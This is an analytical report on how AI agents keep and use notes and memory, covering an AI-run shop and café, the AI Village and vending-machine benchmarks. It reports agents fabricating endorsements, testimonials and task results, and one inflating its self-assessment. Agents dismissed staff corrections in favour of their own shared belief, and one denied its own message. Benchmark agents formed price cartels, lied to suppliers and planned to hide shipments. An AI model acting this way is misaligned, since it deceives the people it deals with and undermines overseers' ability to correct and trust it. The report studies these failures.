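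The harness could instead keep the whole handbook in the agent's context. If the handbook were 3,000 tokens long, it would take up 1.5% of a 200,000-token window, which seems worthwhile given 17 late arrivals. But a hundred documents of that length would need 300,000 tokens and would not fit. A list of their titles, at 20 tokens each, would need only 2,000. The list wouldn't contain the rules, but a line reading "employee handbook: lateness, phones, time off" would remind the agent that there is a document to open.

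A harness can also automatically compare each incoming message with the stored notes and add the closest matches to the input. This would probably have worked for lateness, since the employee's message and the handbook would use similar words. It would work less well for the eggs, because an order for eggs and a note about kitchen equipment have few words in common.

The most dependable cue is an event that ordinary software can detect. A program could compare each employee's arrival times with the schedule and show Luna the rule after the third late arrival. This is like the price check that Anthropic required of its office shopkeeper, and it has the same limit.

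Andon Labs' instruction to do a deep memory search was also a cue, and it worked the first time, which shows that Luna could search its memory and use what it found. The person who gave the instruction already knew that the handbook existed and roughly what it said, so an agent working alone would not have had this reminder. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs sees this as typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions but are weak at retaining knowledge for long periods and at acting without being asked.

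### Where the money went

Neither business has made a profit. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the store's early losses at about $13,000. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* later reported $61,200 left of the original $100,000. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found about $60,000 left and revenue far below the cost of Luna's tokens. The lease costs $7,500 a month. If Andon Labs pays that separately, five months of rent would roughly double the loss.

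The café took in about $5,700 in its first weeks and spent more than $16,000. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that less than $5,000 of the budget remained by May. In the latest account, from November 12, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

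Better recall would not have closed gaps this large. At an assumed $8 each, ten purchases a day at the café would bring in $80, which would not pay one barista, let alone the rent. Wasted gloves and eggs used up some of the starting budget, but the café is now losing money because it has so few customers.

The store has the same problem. In April The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) described empty front windows, no signs, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Five months later the SFGate reporter found nobody else inside on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna chose this stock, so the weak idea was the agent's own error of judgement, and keeping it through months of poor sales may also be a failure to learn. But people who open boutiques often fail too, and the humans involved were not trying very hard to sell. "We're not pushing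 sales," Felix Johnson, the store lead, said in Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

Poor tools directly caused some lost sales. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy a mug because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the clerk to take payment. They exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, Luna sent payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken. At the café, Mona would not have needed to remember past orders if it had seen an up-to-date stock count whenever it placed an order. Hanna Petersson's explanation implies that it did not see one.

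### Forgetful or too kind

Leniency is the best alternative to forgetting as an explanation for the 17 late arrivals. A manager can object to a shop opening 68 minutes late without consulting a handbook. LobsterBlog reports that Luna and Mona approved every request for time off, including seven made at less than 48 hours' notice that left the store closed, and paid more than the market rate. The attendance rule would not have prevented any of this. The two agents ran on models from different companies, so the leniency is not unique to Claude. Luna seems to have treated its staff much as Andon Labs' vending agents had treated their customers.

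Forgetting the rule still made a difference, because Luna recommended the prescribed penalty once it had the rule in front of it, which it had not done in the weeks before. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, blamed the store's losses on Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition, and said a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the employee, while weaker ones would have hesitated more. If the replays included the reminder, they tested how firmly a model acts on a rule it has just been shown, not whether a stronger model would have looked for the rule unprompted. As with the shopkeeper's discounts, a run with the rule in view from the first day would better separate the two explanations.

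Andon Labs has a commercial interest in how these stories come across, because it earns money by testing AI companies' models and in September announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. Barmann calls the store a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. Reporters have seen the empty shop and the café's odd purchases, but the account of the lost handbook comes from Andon Labs' own records. It includes the reminder, which makes the dismissal less impressive, so the company was not simply promoting Luna. The more likely distortion is in which incidents it publishes. Nobody reports the days when Mona orders the right amount of milk, so the anecdotes don't show how often either agent forgets something.

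Luna and Mona may also have done badly because they did not run on the strongest models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Andon Labs tested newer ones. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a shop for funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. Three days gives a new business very little time to find customers, and is too short to show whether an agent would still remember a rule four months after writing it.

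## Unused records and shared false beliefs in the AI Village

The AI Village has run long enough to show what happens to an agent's notes after many months. AI Digest, a charity that helps the public follow developments in AI, started it in April 2025 with four agents that worked for two hours each weekday. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by 2026 it had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day.

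Each agent has its own computer with internet access, a Google account and a memory file, and they all share a group chat. Staff set a new goal every week or few weeks, such as raising money for charity, organising an event or holding a chess tournament. The agents keep their memories from one goal to the next. Viewers could write in the chat at first, but AI Digest closed it to them in summer 2025. Staff now send only a few messages a week, so when an agent makes a mistake, usually only the other agents are there to correct it.

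### Forty actions at a time

An agent in the Village works in short sessions. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to consolidate, which means writing down whatever it wants to remember. The harness appends this entry to the agent's memory file and starts a new session, in which the agent can see the file but not the 40 actions.

When the file passes a maximum length, the agent must rewrite all of it in fewer words. The harness refuses rewrites that are too short, to prevent an agent from deleting most of its record at once. In May 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a rewrite of about 4,000 characters and learned from the refusal that the minimum was 7,500 characters, or roughly 1,200 words, according to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026).

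Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined in the Village's first month, had taken 358,414 actions on its computer by late November 2026, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. At 40 actions a session, that comes to almost 9,000 consolidations.

Binksmith acknowledges that agents sometimes forget important things. For example, an agent may leave its Twitter account out of its memory and never tweet again. The harness has a search tool for such cases. The agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another model reads the chat from that period and answers. But the agent first has to realise that it has forgotten something, and Luna had the same difficulty with its lateness policy.

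### How doubts drop out of a summary

Some memory errors are harder to spot than a forgotten account. Kozobarich describes agents that act on memories such as "I checked the document thoroughly" when no record remains of how thorough the check was.

Suppose an agent opens a shared document, reads the first page and can't scroll any further. All of this stays in its context window while the session lasts. After the 40th action it writes "checked the document, found no problems". A month later it has to shorten its memory file and cuts the line to "document verified". Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before it, but the last one is false because the agent read only the first page.

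An agent that has to shorten its notes will probably cut its doubts before it cuts its conclusion, because later work seems to depend on the conclusion. Kozobarich reports that agents often catch such mistakes within a session by checking their action logs. After several summaries, they have only the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the agents, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle".

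An agent can also add false information when it rewrites its memory. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory contained a long list of discussion threads it had to avoid to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) traces the list to a harmless note in the memory file from before the rewrite. Gemini had noticed that agents on a social network for AIs were talking in circles, and had marked the threads to avoid wasting time on them. When it shortened its memory, it turned this practical advice into a warning about its sanity.

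### Misclicks that Gemini recorded as bugs

In June 2025 AI Digest asked each agent to open an online shop and make as much profit as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept missing the buttons it tried to click. It recorded these failures in its memory as software faults. In a review of 2025, AI Village suggests that these records led Gemini to expect the next misclick to be a fault as well. Gemini became convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help.

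Claude's false note in Pokémon Red was a single line, whereas Gemini's false belief rested on many entries that seemed to confirm one another. Twenty entries about faulty buttons are not 20 independent pieces of evidence if Gemini misread each event in the same way.

Gemini's reports of broken software led other agents to doubt their own computers. During a debating contest in September 2025, the agents stopped debating to document bugs, then found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported, according to AI Digest's timeline. The rest presumably included some real faults, so an agent could not safely assume that it had caused every failure.

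By mid-2026 Gemini believed an intelligent adversary was working against it through its computer. Staff asked the other agents to help, and AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes the conversation. Several agents told Gemini it might be wrong and urged it not to take down its firewall. It agreed to leave the firewall alone, tried its tools again and found they worked. The exchange took nine minutes, and the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later.

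Gemini recorded, kept and used this lesson, since it went back to working on its assigned goals. But it was no better at them than before. It now blamed failures such as missed buttons on bugs instead of an enemy, and the note, though correct, had not improved its clicking. In November 2026, AI Digest's profile still described Gemini as blaming its tools before checking them and backing down only when someone showed it the logs.

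### o3 and the 93 contacts

In May 2025 the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. OpenAI's o3 announced that the group had a list of 93 contacts to invite. The list did not exist, but every other agent accepted that it did. The agents each spent more than eight hours searching for it, at least a sixth of the roughly 48 hours they ran on this goal. They eventually held the event in a San Francisco park with about 23 people.

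The list of 93 contacts may have started as a placeholder. According to AI Village, o3 regularly made up plausible data when it could not find the real data, then forgot that it had done so. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that staff once gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, and when it got stuck, it proposed an invented name and password. The staff then compared models and found that o3 invented data and lost track of the invention far more often than the others. Dropping a few words from a note reading "using a made-up list for now" would leave "using the list". Neither account traces the contacts to such a note, so this origin is likely but not established.

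Placeholders explain o3's belief but not why the other agents shared it. AI Village attributes this to sycophancy, the same eagerness to agree that customers exploited in Anthropic's shopkeeper. The list may also have been more believable because the agents often failed to open files that did exist, so being unable to open it gave them little reason to conclude that there was no list. In August 2025, for example, they spent two days unable to use a form that only o3 could open, until a person found the right link.

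AI Digest eventually removed o3 after months in which it kept spreading false information.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. Tekofsky found that only Heifer International answered. It sent separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

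Opus 4.1 understood its email as a rejection. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned, "They politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and decided that someone at the charity must have reviewed the tool. It told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the page, and that they could use this as social proof, meaning evidence that others already trust a product. The claim then grew from email to email:

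- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and later that a senior director had tested it.
- It told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the page loaded, though o3 had done that.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and named one or two other charities that it had made up.
- Opus 4.1, which had received a rejection itself, ended up with "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

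According to Kozobarich, agents wrote the supposed validation into memory as something to include in all future outreach. By the end, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Lost doubt explains part of this. "Declined but validated" became "validated" in much the way that "checked one page" becomes "verified". But Tekofsky found that Opus 4.1's memory, which is part of every prompt, still contained the rejection alongside the claim of social proof. In terms of the five steps, Opus 4.1 had noticed, recorded, kept and looked up the rejection, but did not apply it when writing to a charity.

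The Claudes exaggerated again in their next campaign, when they built a daily puzzle game and emailed journalists about it. Nobody had given them a false claim to repeat this time, and most of them began accurately, but after five to ten emails they were making things up. Opus wrote that many teachers were using the game in class, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Much of the earlier exaggeration would therefore probably have happened even without Sonnet 4.5's misreading. The pressure to write a persuasive email seems to have caused much of it, and the shared memory gave the agents a common story to exaggerate.

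Across the two campaigns, the Claudes tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Staff later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about 0.06%, in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did so. Agents now need staff approval before they contact people.

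### A document that never existed

People outside the conversation could in principle correct a false belief, but in one case that Kozobarich describes, the agents rejected the correction. They had spent a day searching for a document that they had only imagined, and when staff told them that it did not exist, they took this as an attempt to make them doubt their own memories. They treated their logs of searching for the document and discussing whether it was real as support for their belief, although the logs were evidence only that they had searched.

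An agent running on Opus 4.5 later described the incident in a history of the Village as a formative moment when the agents trusted their shared experience over the authorities. Any agent that reads this history will learn the wrong lesson from the incident.

Something similar happened in a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs. The agents voted out one whose software had failed, and the next day a staff member explained that the fault had been real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them recorded the removed agent in its memory as "falsely claiming platform issues". In the same game, Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having written the message. Opus 4.6 cited the message and its timestamp, but the denial was so confident that other agents came to doubt the evidence, and the agent that had noticed the admission apologised.

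A correction worked much better in February 2026. The agents had long believed that only administrators could publish a website from the shared code store, so many of their sites stayed offline. According to AI Digest, Opus 4.6 found that whoever had created a project could publish its site, a member of staff confirmed this, and Opus 4.6 put a site online at once. Within hours, 30 of the Village's 32 projects were live. It probably helped that any agent could try the new claim and see it work. Searching for a document that does not exist never gives such a clear result, because the agents can always suppose it is in a folder that nobody has opened.

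*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) studies this kind of shared error under controlled conditions. It looks for the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. It introduces a benchmark, ManBench, which covers several kinds of task and several sets of rules for how agents talk to one another. As Kozobarich summarises the experiment, an agent joins a group discussion in which other agents present persuasive but false evidence about a fact that can be checked. The researchers then test whether the agent has taken the falsehood into its memory. Agents absorbed falsehoods even when they contradicted what the agents already knew.

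The agents in the Village were less able to recognize false claims than those in the experiment. Training gives a model many facts about the world to check a claim against, but no information about whether o3 has 93 contacts.

Agreement between agents is good evidence only if they checked separately. Suppose an agent wrongly reports a file as real one time in ten. If three agents each look for the file, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong one time in 1,000. If one agent looks and the other two repeat its report, all three will be wrong one time in ten. In both cases, three agents have reported in the chat that the file exists.

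### Guides that nobody reopened

The agents wrote extensively about how to avoid such mistakes. During a week in autumn 2025 when their goal was to give one another therapy, they wrote a playbook for overcoming recurring problems. In December they completed an 11,000-word protocol for managing memory, though AI Digest reports that in this period they still had trouble telling their own errors from system faults. Kozobarich found that the agents wrote onboarding guides but did not point new agents to them, and that they had to relearn lessons they had already recorded.

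Their largest guide was the Village Operations Handbook, a document of 46 sections and about 16,500 lines that Opus 4.6 built mostly in one day in February 2026. Assuming ten words a line, it was about 220,000 tokens long, too long to fit in a 200,000-token context window. The handbook also repeated the false belief about who could publish websites, so when the agents learned the truth the next day, they had to correct 18 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed seven sessions to complete one of the corrections.

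That same week, more than a dozen agents spent a day extending a log of the Village's history from 276 events to 487. Meanwhile Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in two days about what goes wrong in groups of AI agents, including one in which it argued that the Village needed a synthesis more than another essay.

In May 2026 AI Digest gave the agents one day to improve their memories. Opus 4.7 found that it had sent the same feedback twice during its previous project, although its memory contained a rule to check for this first. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 responded by writing a program, meant to catch duplicates, that blocks a chat message until the agent has filled in a four-part note. Opus 4.7 split its principles into seven rules to read every session and a longer background file to open when needed. Other agents cut their memory files to a few hundred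 words and moved the rest to outside storage, which keeps the prompt short but means the agent must remember to look up more. AI Digest did not measure whether any of this improved the agents' later work.

A program like GPT-5.5's does the last two steps for the agent, looking up the rule and applying it, as the compulsory price check did in Anthropic's shop, though here the agent had written the program itself. The agent still has to use the program, however, and some habits persist despite very detailed records. Opus 4.5 often ended a session one step early, for instance by typing an email and never clicking Send. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model named the habit, numbered each occurrence and kept doing it.

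### Records in a simulated world

Testing whether written records help a group requires comparing agents that can read them with agents that can't. *TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, makes this comparison in a simulated world. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, where they look for food, send messages to their neighbours and leave written objects called artifacts. An agent can spend energy to create offspring, and it dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 steps. Its private memory holds at most 250 tokens, and information can outlive the agent only in messages or artifacts.

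All the agents ran on the same open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers compared eight versions of the world, with five runs of each and a limit of 3,000 steps. In the Inert version, agents could write artifacts but not see any afterwards. The table gives the averages for six versions.

| Version | What was different | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
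|---|---|---|---|
| Core | scarce food, readable artifacts, one step of history | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Inert | nobody could see artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No Motivation | the prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Long Memory | 20 steps of history | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | plentiful food, 20 steps of history | 419 | 3.70 |
| Creative | the prompt encouraged creativity | 108 | 9.62 |

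Claude models read the logs afterwards and counted kinds of behaviour. Groups in the Inert world had the lowest scores for collective memory (0.547) and division of labour (0.213) and split into more communities, 16.6 on average. Individual agents there were also the most aggressive. In the Core world, agents built on one another's artifacts, and the longest chains of descent averaged 175 artifacts. Kozobarich concludes that artifacts matter only when agents reuse them, and compares the Inert world with the Village's unread guides.

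The results support this for shared knowledge, though a group whose members cannot read any documents is almost bound to score badly on collective memory. The results do not show that reading artifacts helped agents survive. Inert populations lasted about a third longer than Core ones, and the researchers suggest this was probably because their agents had less to take in. Long Memory populations, whose agents had more to take in, lasted less than half as long as Core ones. With only five runs of each version, some of these differences may be chance, but they are a reason to doubt that the Village would do better if its agents read everything they had written.

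TerraLingua also made reuse much easier than the Village does. When an agent steps onto a square with an artifact, the harness adds the artifact's text to the agent's prompt. On average, 41% of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6% of outsiders. An agent in the Village has to remember that the handbook exists, open it and find the right one of 46 sections. Kozobarich notes that even the tool for searching the Village's history has not made the Village's records part of the agents' everyday work.

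### Newer models and outside checks

The Village's agents improved markedly during 2025. AI Village reports that o3 often abandoned its goals for spreadsheets and hallucinated having a phone or a budget, and that GPT-5.2 had done neither. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed despair when something failed, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going. Opus 4.5 played 15 games in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet 3.7 managed eight of each. The later models started with empty memories, so the improvement came mostly from the models and not from the Village's accumulated records.

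AI Digest's main account of late 2026 covers July to November, when each agent pursued a goal of its own. Claude Opus 5 began with word puzzles, but a person redirected it to mathematics, where it searched for counterexamples to published conjectures. AI Digest reports that it disproved 481 conjectures and retracted 15 mistaken claims. But in September it admitted to ignoring a lesson in its own notes, and in October it announced a disproof that it had already made months before, then withdrew it within the hour. It also had a program that compared each new target with its earlier results, which by mid-October had prevented 46 repeats.

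The other agents checked this work by running Opus 5's verification programs from scratch, and new arrivals adopted the practice. In one case, four agents ran a program and found nothing wrong, but two others then read its code and found two defects. Rerunning a program repeats any mistake in it, just as several agents can repeat one agent's mistake about a file. Opus 5 recognized this itself and stopped describing such reruns as independent verification.

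Over the same months, DeepSeek-V3.2 was meant to build relationships with agents outside the Village. It reported seven comments from software maintainers and scored its own work 98.2. In September, Opus 4.8 discovered that the comments had never been posted. DeepSeek's command tool had been failing without any error message, and DeepSeek had invented the missing results. Its score dropped to about 30, but it kept describing other agents' work from memory and getting it wrong.

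DeepSeek-V3.2 is an older model than Opus 5, which probably explains some of the contrast. The tasks also differed. A program can confirm a counterexample regardless of what an agent remembers about it, but no similar test can show whether a relationship is going well.

### What the Village cannot measure

AI Digest calls the events in the Village existence proofs, which show that something can happen but not how often. Each model normally has only one copy there, with one memory, so nobody can tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro blames its tools because of how Google trained it or because of what it wrote in June 2025. A researcher could start one copy of Gemini with its old memory file and another with an empty one, give both the same shop to set up, and count how often each calls a misclick a bug.

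AI Digest came closest to a controlled comparison when it added a second copy of Opus 4.5 that ran in a harness based on Claude Code. It noticed no major difference between the two copies in four months, which makes it less likely that the Village's own harness causes most failures, at least for that model.

Comparisons between years are especially unreliable. The agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the 2026 models were far more capable. Tekofsky explains that most of the 2025 donations came from viewers, and that fewer people watched in 2026, when AI agents were no longer a novelty and viewers could not join the chat.

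Many failures also came from operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which the early 2025 models were particularly bad at. Those agents would probably have done better with text commands alone. Many of the accounts of 2026 are summaries written by Claude models, and AI Digest labels these summaries as possibly inaccurate. One calls the belief about publishing websites a year-long misconception, when the Village was less than eleven months old. Another says no charity replied to the agents in October 2025, but Heifer International sent two rejections.

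Sharing information sometimes helped the agents. When they competed to finish the most online games, they announced which ones they were beating, and agents that switched to those games scored higher than they would have alone. In a rerun without the shared chat, agents stuck with whichever game they had tried first. But AI Digest has also given some of the Village's goals to a single agent, and reports that it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

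## Tests that measure learning from experience directly

The AI Village, the Pokémon streams and Anthropic's office shop all lack a comparison that would show how much notes help an agent. To measure learning, a researcher has to plan that comparison before the agent starts work.

### What a test of learning needs

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop for a year, keeps notes, and finishes with $10,000. If the same agent without notes finishes with $9,800, the notes added about $200.

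One pair of runs is not enough, because an agent can do very differently on two attempts at the same job. Suppose final balances have a standard deviation of about $2,000 across runs, and agents average $10,000 with notes and $8,000 without. With five runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about $1,265, so luck could plausibly explain the whole $2,000 difference. With 20 runs of each, the standard error falls to about $630, and luck is unlikely to explain it.

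To test whether an agent learns from experience, researchers have to give it a sequence of related tasks. Running a shop for a year works, because a supplier who overcharged in March may still be there in June. Even a perfect memory would not help an agent with a list of unrelated puzzles. Researchers also have to score the agent throughout, because a single total at the end does not show whether it improved. Comparing the agent with a person doing the same job, or with a simple fixed strategy such as reordering the same ten products every Monday, helps show how much there is to learn. If the fixed strategy earns as much as the agent, the agent gained nothing by adjusting.

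The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues met several of these conditions, though its streams of tasks were short. The PokéAgent Challenge scored entries only on how soon they beat the first gym.

### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) put nine models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It searched the web for products and wholesalers and ordered by email. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula calculated each day's sales from prices, day of the week, month, weather and variety of stock. A second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine and collecting cash.

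The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, it had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it could search by meaning. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's net worth, which was its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

One person with no prior knowledge of the task played through a chat window for five hours and finished with $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and o3-mini $906.86, while the other seven models averaged less than $600. The person's run covered 67 simulated days and o3-mini's longest covered 222, so these totals compare businesses that ran for different lengths of time. A single run also doesn't measure how much results vary between people.

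Sonnet learned some things in its best run. It tracked the average daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never discovered. It also wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped it reason, and the latest summaries were probably still in its context window.

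Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, usually after the same small mistake. The agent told its helper to fill the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email, but the goods only came later that day, so the helper reported an error. Checking again the next day would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead decided the system had failed and closed the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, and it refused every later prompt to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, after the same mistake, it wrote its tool requests as ordinary sentences for about 1,300 messages, so the harness ran none of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a wholesaler of keeping its money and gave it one second to pay $30,926.50.

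### Did a full context window cause the collapses?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether long inputs could explain these failures. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token window filled up. The correlation across the nine models was only 0.167, and they concluded that the breakdowns do not seem to stem from memory limits.

That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling around day 25, although its window would have taken until day 111 to fill. The correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. Seven of the nine models stopped selling between 2 and 51 days after their windows had filled. We would expect a delay like this if losing old messages hurt the agents, because the harness only starts dropping messages when the window is full. But the higher correlation doesn't prove that losing messages stopped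 the sales either, because a model that uses few tokens a day gets through more days before its window fills and also before it reaches whatever else stops its sales.

An experiment with GPT-4o mini is better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's conclusion. They ran the model five times each with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger windows. It used its memory tools about equally often in all three. Keeping more of the history did not prevent collapse, at least in this one fairly weak model. The typical mistake about deliveries also came soon after the wholesaler's email, when the agent could probably still see it.

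### Vending-Bench 2

The models in that paper are long out of date. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a full year and scores the agent only on its final bank balance. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, substitute worse goods or go out of business. Deliveries can come late, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

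The table's figures come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its September report, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which come from a November Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Andon Labs' figures are averages of five or six runs.

| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
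| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs publishes margins of error of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7.

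Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of that. The $844 human figure in the first version was instead the score of a person who played.

According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year and show no sign of getting worse. In the first Vending-Bench, by contrast, every model used its tools less as the simulation went on. The record score has risen by about $822 a month as companies have released new models. That rise comes from better weights, not experience, because each new model starts the year from scratch.

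Fable 5.2 had some knowledge of the test because it had seen the original paper in training. 新智元 quotes it recalling that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the low score. Prior knowledge probably helped Fable 5 in Pokémon FireRed, but here it seems to have made Fable 5.2 less willing to try things.

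### Lying and price-fixing

Anthropic's first office shopkeeper gave discounts to customers who asked for them. In July 2026, Andon Labs reported very different behaviour in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run vending machines at the same location. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email one another under human names and write to their "management". Management replied that it might or might not act on their reports, and it never did. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

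Andon Labs later wrote that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links this kind of conduct to the model's record balance of $11,182. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, that figure is the average of runs in which Opus 5 was alone in the simulation, though the article presents it as the result of a competition. Price-fixing therefore can't have contributed to the score, but lying to suppliers may have.

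Andon Labs' September report gives examples of such lies. On the sixth day of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked for and been refused, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and claimed that a previous distributor had charged those lower prices.

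An agent that had forgotten the price of soda could write a similar email, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. By this standard, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Grok also wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In terms of the five steps, Grok noticed an opportunity and recorded it as a rule for later. The office shopkeeper needed to take this kind of note, though Grok did it for a dishonest purpose.

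The naivety of agents that learn only through notes therefore depends on their training and instructions. The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts, while the office shopkeeper spent its days talking to colleagues of the people who had made it. Dishonesty does not seem necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, made about $4,300 more than Opus 5.

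### Why a high balance does not show learning

Suppose one agent makes $30 profit every day of the year. Another makes nothing on the first day and a little more each day until it makes $60 on the last. If both start with $500, both finish with about $11,450. Only the second agent got better at the job, but a leaderboard of final balances would rank them equal.

Even the second agent's rising profits might not come from learning. With $5,000 it can fill the machine and order enough to get wholesale prices, which it can't do with $500, so its profits would grow even if it never changed its strategy. Sales also depend on the season. A better measure would be the price the agent pays for the same can of drink each month, or the difference in profit between two copies of the agent after the harness deletes one copy's notes in July.

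*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, makes the related criticism that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It also examines how performance changes over time. In Andon Labs' test with real online businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra came first without making a sale, partly because, as Faisal reports, it spent just $65 per business on advertising.

Testing notes properly in Vending-Bench 2 would not be very expensive. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Twenty runs with notes and 20 without would cost about $4,200 with GPT-6 Sol, or $32,400 with Astra.

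### Notes in Slay the Spire

Anthropic has compared models with and without notes in a different game, Slay the Spire, in which the player fights a series of battles with a deck of cards, adds cards along the way, and starts over after dying. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that giving the model files to keep notes in improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the game's final act three times more often.

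The launch announcement contains these two ratios and no scores. Fable 5's improvement would be three times as large if the notes added 2 points to Opus 4.8's score and 6 to Fable 5's, or if they added 20 and 60. Reaching the final act three times more often could mean three games in 100 instead of one, or nine in ten instead of three. The announcement does not give the number of games, how Anthropic measured performance, or any details of the harness, and it doesn't explain whether the files carried over from one game to the next. If Anthropic cleared them after each game, the test measured how well notes make up for a limited context window during a single game. If they carried over, it measured whether the model plays better because of its earlier games.

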